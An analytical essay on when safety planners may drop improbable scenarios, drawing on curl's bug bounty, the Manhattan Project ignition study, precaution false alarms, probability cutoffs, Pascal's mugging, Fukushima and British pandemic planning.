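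The administration also could not have applied the doctrine to everything. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a review of Suskind's book, notes that the administration obviously did not treat every 1 per cent threat as a certainty. Officials still had to choose among threats, and the doctrine did not help them because it treated a 1 per cent threat like a 60 per cent one. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* argues that this way of working tends to confirm what people already assumed. That is a critic's judgement, not a measured effect, but it is what one would expect if an unstated filter had replaced an explicit one.

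### What it cost curl to read everything

curl is a free program for transferring data, and its code runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. From April 2019 the project paid a reward, or bug bounty, to people who reported genuine security flaws. Anyone could send a report, and volunteers checked each one. The bounty had turned up 81 genuine vulnerabilities by July 2025, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

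By then, however, only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had proved genuine. About 20 per cent were "AI slop", worthless reports written with a language model. The remaining three-quarters were neither genuine vulnerabilities nor recognised as slop, so slop was only part of the problem. Each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With one genuine report in 20, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability, and some of its seven members might have had only three hours a week for curl.

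Stenberg first tried milder remedies. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project then ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. This removed the reward for guessing without requiring anyone to judge which reports were plausible. Reports then fell substantially, although *curl security moves again* (2026) notes that the project changed reporting platforms at the same time, which may have contributed.

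In March curl returned to its old platform, still without rewards, and the reports were much better. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15 to 16 per cent of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all were written with AI. Many other open-source projects saw the same trends, so better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement than the end of curl's bounty does.

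Some users still urged Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that this would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed. Such a rule would have been bad even in 2025. That October, in *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2025) reported that the team had worked through 809 possible issues found by two AI tools and confirmed roughly 120 of them (about 15 per cent).

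Accurate reports can exhaust a small team too. By May 2026, curl was receiving them at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (2026). Since 26 October, the project has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, where outsiders can help, and to keep only more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. He also wants to reject more reports about strange combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use. This is a plausibility filter, but the team at least looks at each report first, and under curl's disclosure policy, it must explain every rejection.

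*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a November email in which an AI scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to the security archive of Stenberg's blog, the curl team confirmed 11 per cent as vulnerabilities and classed 36 of the 45 as ordinary bugs. One finding was backwards, and its recommended patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

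### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the air?

Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, one of the project's leading physicists, recalled in a 1991 interview that Edward Teller had given the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work "put the question really at rest" (quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314). Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes LA-602, the report that summarised the calculations. The report dates from 1946, the year after the first nuclear test, so it does not show exactly what the physicists had established before the test.

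The calculation compared how fast a mass of very hot air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and react. It loses energy because hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around them. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

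The reaction can sustain itself only if this ratio falls below 1, and they found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for instance, that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and that all the energy released stayed where it was produced. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains. Planners don't need to know the true values if even the most pessimistic assumptions cannot produce the harm.

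The safety factor became small at extreme temperatures, which the physicists found "disquieting". But reaching those temperatures would have required bombs far larger than any they were considering. Even with such bombs, the air would also have lost energy as light picked it up from the hot electrons and carried it away. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor.

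The physicists analysed the scenario before they dropped it, so strictly speaking they did not use a plausibility filter. With everyone's life at stake, even a tiny probability would have mattered. The analysis took a few experts' time and produced a written argument that other physicists could check.

### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution often say it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen and Tickner (2013) tested this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then compared each case with current scientific reviews, starting with those by international bodies.

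A case counted as a false alarm if a government had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk was not real. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
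| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Precaution traded one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four cases were a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the American swine flu programme of 1976. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after a new strain infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. The programme also diverted resources from other health risks. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. Officials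 worried that distributing it would then take too long, but storing it would have spared people the side effects.

The count of four depends heavily on the definitions. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, the total would be 36, or 41 per cent of the list. If the 11 unregulated alarms were also groundless, it would be 47, more than half. One of the 11 is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. It was plainly a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, but Hansen and Tickner do not count it because no government restricted the vaccine.

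Hansen and Tickner think that the decisions on swine flu and saccharin were defensible given what scientists knew, so someone with a stricter definition of a false alarm might count only two. They acknowledge that other researchers could sort the cases differently. The list includes only alarms that someone had publicly criticised, so it would miss a needless precaution that nobody complained about.

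Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are much rarer than missed dangers. But they did not collect missed dangers in the same way, so their study better supports the narrower claim that critics of regulation have found few clear examples of false alarms. They also suggest that regulators' procedures already concentrate on avoiding false alarms. If so, the study mostly shows that false alarms are rare among suspected dangers that have passed a strict filter. By contrast, the curl team checked every report it received, and about 95 per cent of those from early 2025 were not genuine vulnerabilities.

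### When it is safe to drop a scenario

For screening to help, checking a scenario has to take little effort compared with the harm it could cause. A programmer can test a reported flaw in hours, and a few physicists could check whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. It also helps if people understand the mechanism well enough to calculate a worst case. The physicists knew how hot gas loses energy, but regulators in 1977 could not have known that saccharin causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that does not apply to people.

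Quick feedback makes mistakes easier to correct. Ford's government learned within one winter that swine flu had not returned. If curl's team wrongly rejects a report, someone else may soon find the same flaw, and the team can then release a corrected version. This only partly reverses the mistake, because users may be slow to install the new version and attackers may have used the flaw in the meantime.

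Few cases meet all these conditions. An atmospheric fire would have been irreversible, and nobody would have survived to learn from the mistake, so the physicists needed a much more careful argument than a programmer needs to reject a bug report. The Oroville team could have checked the rock cheaply, but it got little feedback because the chute was rarely used, and flooding the valley would have been irreversible.

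## How much risk can a cutoff discard?

A cutoff limits the probability of each scenario that planners drop, but not the total. Suppose a dam team drops every possible failure with a yearly probability below one in 1,000, and this removes 31 failures, as many as the Oroville team dropped. Their combined probability could be up to 31 in 1,000 a year. If the failures are independent and each is just under the cutoff, the chance that at least one happens in 50 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁵⁰, or about 79 per cent. If they share a cause, such as weak rock, they will tend to happen together, which lowers the chance of at least one failure but leaves the expected number the same.

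The length of the period matters as much as the number of scenarios. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability of one in 10,000 or less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he reasoned that a healthy man of 56 disregards the chance of dying within 24 hours, which mortality tables put at about one in 10,190. But people may be wrong to disregard such a risk. A daily risk of that size also adds up to about 3.5 per cent over a year, so a man who disregards the chance of dying today may still sensibly make a will.

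### Small probabilities and large losses

A cutoff on probability alone also ignores how bad a scenario would be. A rough way to include severity is to calculate how much loss protection could prevent in an average year:

preventable loss per year = yearly probability × loss × share of the loss that protection would prevent

| | Rare catastrophe | Common accident |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
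| Loss | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| Share preventable | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Preventable loss per year | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Verdict with a cutoff of one in 10,000 | Drop | Keep |

The cutoff keeps the common accident and drops the catastrophe, although protection against the catastrophe could be worth ten times as much. These figures are upper limits on what a study is worth, because some studies find nothing useful and protection costs money. But even if only one study in five led to effective protection, studying the catastrophe would be worth up to $200,000 for each year of protection.

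The same formula gives the probability at which a study pays for itself. If a study costs $100,000 and its findings stay useful for a year, the break-even probability is $100,000 ÷ (loss × share preventable). That is one in ten for the $10 million accident and one in a million for the $1 trillion catastrophe. To use a cutoff that varies with the loss, planners need a rough estimate of the loss before they screen, which is often easier to get than the probability. For example, planners could see from a map that a great many people lived below Oroville Dam.

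### Splitting one scenario into many

Suppose a chemical works has a scenario with an annual probability of one in 100,000, well above its cutoff of one in a million. An analyst divides it into 20 equally likely variants, by which valve sticks and which shift is on duty. Each variant now has a probability of one in two million, so the team drops all 20, even though the plant is as dangerous as before. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because conscientious people tend to write more detailed scenarios.

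In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Smith (2022) describes a householder who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. ("De minimis" risks are those small enough to ignore.) One house in 10,000 in the area has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. With a cutoff of one in 15,000, the householder would consider the risk of "asbestos dust" but ignore "blue asbestos dust" and "brown asbestos dust", which are each at one in 20,000. Whether it is acceptable to drill therefore depends on whether the householder lists asbestos as one risk or two.

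The 20 variants at the chemical works have the same total expected loss as the original scenario. The problem arises when planners apply a cutoff before adding. They can avoid most of it by grouping scenarios that the same protection would stop, adding their probabilities, and only then applying the cutoff. If one relief valve would prevent all 20 variants, the relevant probability for deciding whether to install it is the combined one in 100,000. If variants overlap, the sum will be somewhat too high, but at this stage overestimating is safer than underestimating. Adding steps to a scenario also lowers its calculated probability, which matters for arguments about AI risk that multiply a long chain of estimates.

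### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the experts' argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

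where P(X|A) means the probability of X given that A is true. In their example, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that their calculation is flawed, so a refined calculation that gave one in a trillion would barely change it. Uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The same uncertainty would hardly change an estimate of 10 per cent.

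Retraction rates are one way to check the guess that the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers. It estimated that the rate would be between one and ten in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also be wrong without being bad enough to retract. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that physics may be more reliable than medicine, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

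A flaw can be in the underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo test of an American hydrogen bomb, its designers predicted a yield of four to eight megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Worst-case assumptions like those in the atmospheric-fire calculation would not have helped the designers, because they guard against poor data but not against overlooking a whole process.

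Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders, machines that smash atoms or parts of atoms together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and stars have survived them. From this they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, far larger than the calculated risk.

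The argument turned out to have a gap. After the collider had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe that it had been destroyed. When they corrected for this, however, they estimated an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion a year. So the case supports the claim that safety arguments contain hidden flaws, but not the assumption that a flaw makes disaster much more likely.

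That assumption is central to the dispute over whether the Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, could create dangerous black holes. The main safety analysis, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, found no significant risk and gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below one in 10⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

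Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk of disaster from the collider would have to be for it to be acceptable. A disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and a disaster occurs, P(X|not A) × P(not A), must be below about 0.00000015. If the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume the chance was that low without a further argument.

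Few people would know what number to put there, and the result depends almost entirely on it. Someone who considers planet-eating black holes far-fetched, regardless of the safety analysis, might choose one in a billion. The total would then be one in 10 trillion, and the expected number of deaths would be less than 0.001. The formula shows which number people disagree about, but not whose estimate is right.

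A second, independent argument can reduce the risk from flaws. Giddings and Mangano gave several, including that black holes should evaporate and that, even if they did not, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Suppose two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if both fail is also one in 1,000. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail one time in a million, which adds one in a billion to the total risk. But if both rely on a premise with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, this adds at least one in 10 million, however careful the rest of the work is.

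This limits how low a cutoff can usefully be. Under the assumptions in the original example, no single argument can justify putting a risk below one in a million, so a team with a cutoff of one in 10 million could never drop a scenario based on one calculation. It would need a second line of argument or a good reason to think the scenario is unlikely even if the calculation is wrong.

### Failures nobody has seen

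Planners can apply these formulas only to scenarios that somebody has listed. Kaplan and Garrick's category called "other" covers the rest, but a category needs a probability before anyone can compare it with a cutoff. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate one while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. For incidents, it works like this:

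chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of incidents

If an operator has recorded 200 incidents and 30 kinds of failure appear exactly once, the estimate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 per cent. Each of those 30 incidents would have surprised someone who knew only about the other 199, so the next incident probably has about a 15 per cent chance of being a new kind. Of the next 20 incidents, about three should be of kinds that the operator has never seen, and even a perfect screen of the known kinds would do nothing about them.

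The estimate gives the total probability of all unseen kinds, but does not identify them or indicate how much harm they would do. It is also rough. Under a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the chance that the true total is at least ten percentage points above its average for samples of 200 incidents could be as high as 14 per cent.

The method assumes that every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution (Skorski, 2021, *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*). This means that each kind of failure keeps the same probability, and one incident does not make another more likely. Changing technology breaks both conditions. A new version of a machine can fail in ways that were impossible in the old one and so are missing from the old records. Engineers also fix the faults they find, so familiar failures become rarer and new kinds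 make up a larger share of the rest. In both cases, 15 per cent is likely to be too low.

Clustered incidents can also make the estimate too low. If one faulty update produces 50 nearly identical failures, the records grow to 250 incidents but still contain 30 singletons. The estimate then falls to 12 per cent, even though the operator has learned nothing about other faults.

The estimate also depends on how people divide failures into kinds. If they record the exact part and hour, all 200 incidents may be unique, and the estimated chance of a new kind would then be 100 per cent. If they use only "equipment" and "human error", the estimate will probably be zero. A sensible compromise is to count two failures as the same kind if the same precaution would have prevented both. Zero is usually the wrong guess for the chance of a new kind. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme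 for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assigning zero probability to everything absent from a sample, but also notes that no estimator is reliable for every possible distribution.

### Pascal's mugging

All these calculations give planners reasons to lower their cutoffs. The main philosophical objection to abolishing cutoffs is that tiny chances of vast harm would then dominate every decision. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a dialogue and takes its title from a name coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth an expected 100 happy days, far more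 than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more days.

The trick also works with threats. In Smith's version, a stranger says he will start a nuclear war unless he gets the wallet. A one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, multiplied by several billion deaths, gives several expected deaths. A safety team that ranked scenarios purely by expected loss could be manipulated in the same way by anyone who invented a terrible enough catastrophe.

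A real disaster can kill at most the roughly eight billion people alive today. A one-in-10-quadrillion chance of killing all of them amounts to less than a millionth of an expected death, which a team could safely ignore without any special rule. Probabilities that small matter only if we count a much larger population, usually future generations. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger counts future generations to get a free pint in a pub, using realistic chances that everyday actions might affect humanity's long-term future.

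One proposed solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who always maximise expected value will sometimes needlessly end up poor and close to death. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* adds that people can still weigh the remaining outcomes in the usual way. But proposed cutoffs differ widely. Buffon's was one in 10,000, whereas *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* reports that the philosopher Christian Tarsney has suggested about one in a billion for practical purposes, on the grounds that people are already uncertain how much good and bad the world will contain.

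Monton's proposal has a more extreme version of the asbestos problem. A shuffled pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so the probability of each order is below any cutoff anyone would use, yet one of them must come up. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is obviously worth playing, but the probability of each payout is below the cutoff, so a player who ignored all such payouts would have nothing left to evaluate.

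*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a repair called tail discounting. Planners would rank the outcomes from worst to best and disregard a bad outcome, except to break ties, only if the combined probability of all outcomes at least that bad is below the cutoff. They would treat the best outcomes the same way. The householder would now have to consider asbestos, because the two kinds are equally bad and together have a probability of one in 10,000. The chemical works would keep at least 19 of its 20 variants. If the variants differ in severity, though, it would oddly discard the worst one.

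It is also hard to decide whether to apply a cutoff to risks separately or together. If a factory's emissions will certainly kill one person in a city of a million, and nobody knows who, each resident faces a one-in-a-million risk. A cutoff applied to each resident's risk could dismiss a death that is certain to happen. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that such rules either ignore risks like this or are unusable by people with limited time and information. Adding up all the risks avoids the first fault but requires much of the work that a filter is supposed to save. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, continue the argument with Aven and a colleague, who consider the principle useful in practice.

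### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that no way of valuing risky prospects avoids all of these difficulties. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

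There are three ways to respond:

- **Timid:** refuse some trade along the way, even though it would reduce the probability only slightly and no prize, however large, would make up for that.
- **Reckless:** accept every trade, and so give up a certain good for almost no chance of an enormous one.
- **Non-transitive:** say that each ticket is better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first.

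Beckstead and Thomas find the timid and reckless answers implausible for many kinds of goods, and are not inclined to accept the non-transitive one. The paradox also works in reverse for harms. A team with a strict cutoff of one in a million is timid, because it would study an accident that kills 1,000 people with a probability of 1.01 in a million but ignore one that kills a billion with a probability of 0.99 in a million. A team with no cutoff could be reckless, accepting a severe and certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a much greater one. One way out is to hold that harm stops getting much worse beyond some point, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, since an extra year of suffering seems just as bad however many came before it.

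Planners who use a cutoff can at least choose which decisions the timid answer makes worse. A cutoff of one in 1,000 affects decisions about ordinary floods and fires, while a cutoff of one in a billion affects very few decisions a safety team will ever face.

### Which real risks are this small?

Particle colliders are among the few real cases that the dispute might affect, depending on which probability estimate one accepts. Mangano's estimate of one in 10⁴⁰ is below every proposed cutoff, but a pessimistic reading of Ord and colleagues' formula gives about one in 10 million, which is above Tarsney's cutoff. Collisions with large asteroids, at roughly one in a billion a year, are borderline. At that rate, an impact that killed a billion people would average one death a year, and governments pay to assess the danger.

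The dispute also affects arguments for putting the far future first. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. But he says it is hard to find a principle that defeats the usual arguments for protecting the long-term future without also defeating the case for fastening a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors.

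Most of the scenarios that safety teams drop are far more likely than a one-in-a-billion event. Even the use of Oroville's emergency spillway, at once in 800 years, was more than a million times as likely as that in any given year. Cheney's 1 per cent and the classes of nuclear accident that planners excluded but that later happened were also too likely to count as Pascal's muggings.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the same answer to the objection that concern about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging, describing the claimed probabilities of disaster as "very far from tiny". Those probabilities may be mistaken, but a critic who thinks a 5 per cent estimate should be one in a billion has to explain a 50-million-fold difference, and cannot do so by pointing to the size of the possible harm.

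## Which excluded scenarios later happened?

American nuclear regulators, a Japanese power company, British emergency planners and the US agency for offshore drilling each excluded a kind of disaster that they later had to deal with. Their reasoning is known because they wrote it down and investigators later went through the files.

### Class 9 accidents

In December 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, proposed rules for the environmental reports that companies had to submit before building or running a reactor. It sorted accidents into nine classes, from trivial (Class 1) to very serious (Class 9). Companies had to assess the environmental consequences of every class except Class 1, because its consequences were trivial, and Class 9, because its accidents were so improbable.

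Class 9 covered chains of failures worse than the design basis, the set of accidents a plant is built to withstand. People used the term loosely for a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts. The Commission acknowledged that the consequences could be severe, but argued that multiple physical barriers, quality checks, testing and cautious design made such accidents so improbable that the environmental risk was "extremely low". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the regulatory work, and one of its officials sent a Georgia power company a policy statement that reprints this reasoning and lists the objections to it (Tedesco, 1981). One objection was that the Commission had offered no analysis showing the accidents were improbable enough to ignore. Safety measures are a good reason to expect few accidents, but listing them does not establish a probability,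 and several barriers can fail together.

The proposal never became a final rule, but regulators followed it for more than eight years. They made a few exceptions, including one for floating nuclear plants, where a molten core could fall into the water and contaminate it. NRC staff did not think a core melt was more likely at sea, but they examined it because the consequences could be worse. NRC's *NEPA Review of Accident Risks* records that such exceptions caused substantial delays, apparently because the applicants had not known that the usual exemption covered only a limited range of designs and sites.

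In December 1978 a federal appeals court also accepted the exclusion, upholding permission to build a reactor in Florida and confirming that the NRC did not have to consider Class 9 accidents, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979). The NRC already had a detailed 1975 study of reactor risks that estimated the probability of core melts. But in September 1978 a review group reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The NRC accepted this finding in January 1979 but continued to exclude Class 9 accidents.

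On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, after a sequence of failures that some engineers had warned about. The accident undermined the claim that core melts were too improbable to discuss. It did not undermine the claim that they posed little risk to the environment, because the containment building held most of the radioactive material.

The NRC withdrew the proposal in June 1980. In an options paper, NRC staff called Class 9 a "vaguely defined grouping" and listed a more objective analysis of accident risks among the advantages of abolishing it. Under the new policy, environmental reviews had to cover core melts, give about equal attention to the probability of a release and its consequences, and identify the major uncertainties. The NRC expected the conclusions about risk to be much the same as before, but outsiders could now see and dispute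 the estimates.

### The wave at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) based the tsunami defences of its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on a tide gauge reading taken after the 1960 Chilean earthquake, when the sea at a port 50 km to the south rose to 3.122 metres above the local reference level. TEPCO took that as the height of the highest tsunami the plant would face. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), engineers in the 1960s commonly relied on historical records but added cautious assumptions to allow for rare extremes. TEPCO made no such allowance in its estimate, although the main buildings stood on ground at least 10 metres above the reference level. The 3.122-metre figure was still the plant's official design basis in March 2011.

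The records went back only a few hundred years and showed no large earthquake in the ocean trench directly off Fukushima. In 1980 the seismologists Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the largest known earthquakes in subduction zones, where one of the Earth's plates slides beneath another. Their results seemed to explain the lack of large earthquakes off Fukushima. Magnitude 9 earthquakes had happened only where the sinking plate was less than about 80 million years old and moving faster than five centimetres a year. This made physical sense because young rock is warmer and more buoyant, so it should press harder against the plate above, while old, dense rock should slide down more easily. The sea floor off north-east Japan is about 140 million years old. Monastersky, in *Japan's Giant Shock Rattles Ideas about Earthquake Behavior*, reports that the region's history seemed to support the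 theory, and that Japanese seismologists did not consider such great earthquakes a threat there.

The theory cannot have influenced TEPCO's choice of design wave, made 14 years earlier, but it gave people a reason not to worry about the gap in the records. The pattern probably appeared only because the records were short. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and the seismometer dates only from the 1880s, so most subduction zones had not had their largest earthquake since measurements began. EARTH Magazine's *Superquakes, supercycles and global earthquake clustering* notes that researchers had never really tested such relationships. In 2004, an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more struck off Sumatra, where the theory allowed magnitude 8 at most. By 2007, seismologists using better data had found that the correlation disappeared.

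Tsunami deposits near Sendai, north of the plant, also provided older evidence. In 2001 Japanese researchers studying them proposed that giant waves arrived every 800 to 1,100 years, most recently in 869. If such waves come at random about once in 1,000 years, a 400-year record has a two-in-three chance of containing none. The chance of at least one during the 40 years Fukushima Daiichi had been running by 2011 was about 4 per cent. However, the deposits did not show how high a wave would be at the plant.

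TEPCO revised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, and raised some pumps. It used a standard method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which based the earthquake for each zone on the historical record and included no source in the trench off Fukushima. But a government research body had proposed that a large earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2008 TEPCO therefore took a model of the earthquake that caused the 1896 tsunami, farther north, and moved it to the sea off Fukushima. This produced a wave of 8.4 to 10.2 metres in front of the reactors and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres.

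TEPCO built no interim protection against such a wave. It pointed out that no large earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, that the standard method did not require it to assume one, and that other institutions did not assume one either. A government disaster council had considered the idea in 2007 and rejected it because no earthquake had happened there before. TEPCO asked the engineers' society to review the question in 2009 and set up its own working group in 2010. After the accident, a spokesman said the 2008 calculation assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. This defence is circular, because the models lacked a source off Fukushima because the records showed no earthquake there, and the dispute was about whether the records went back far enough.

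On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a 13.1-metre tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the water reached 15.5 metres on the site. The flooding knocked out 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators, and three reactors melted down.

The match between 15.7 and 15.5 metres is partly luck. TEPCO had assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8.3, which releases roughly a tenth of the energy of the actual one, and had not foreseen that waves from different parts of the fault would arrive together. Its calculation for the area in front of the reactors was about three metres too low, so a sea wall built to match it might have failed. But the 2008 result showed that the sea could reach the ground the buildings stood on, and moving a generator uphill would have helped whatever the exact height of the wave.

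Another company had similar records but built its plant higher. In 1968, planners of the Onagawa plant, which is closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake, also estimated a maximum tsunami of about three metres. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) explains that they also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. They did not know how high those waves had been locally, so they added a margin and put the plant at 14.8 metres. In 2011 the sea rose about 13 metres there, and the reactors shut down safely. Onagawa's planners did have more reason to worry than TEPCO, because the narrow inlets on that coast amplify waves. TEPCO had cut its site down from a natural height of about 30 metres, partly to make it easier to pump seawater.

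Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that planners should assume the largest known earthquake on a coast could happen anywhere along it. TEPCO's 2008 calculation roughly indicates what that rule would have produced. Before the accident, Japan's regulator reportedly could not change the design basis of an existing plant. Japan replaced the regulator in 2012, and the safety rules that took effect in 2013 apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

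### 820,000 deaths or 200

From 2005 until Covid-19, British planners left out pandemics of any disease except influenza. They ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country and put its probability at about 3 per cent a year.

The government's classified risk assessment used a reasonable worst-case scenario to represent each group of risks. A scenario had to reach the minimum likelihood and sufficiently represent the consequences. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, compares the only two scenarios for human infectious disease.

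| Year of assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from a new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The health department based its smaller scenario solely on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003 before health workers contained it. In 2013 an expert committee had called an outbreak on that scale "likely", but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department nevertheless put the scenario's death toll at 200.

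Planners also made opposite assumptions about the response in the two scenarios. They ignored any measures that might slow influenza but assumed that basic contact tracing would control the new disease. Some of the 4,100-fold difference between the 2019 death estimates may therefore reflect an assumption that the response would succeed. Nobody considered how much contact tracing the country would need if a new disease spread as widely as influenza.

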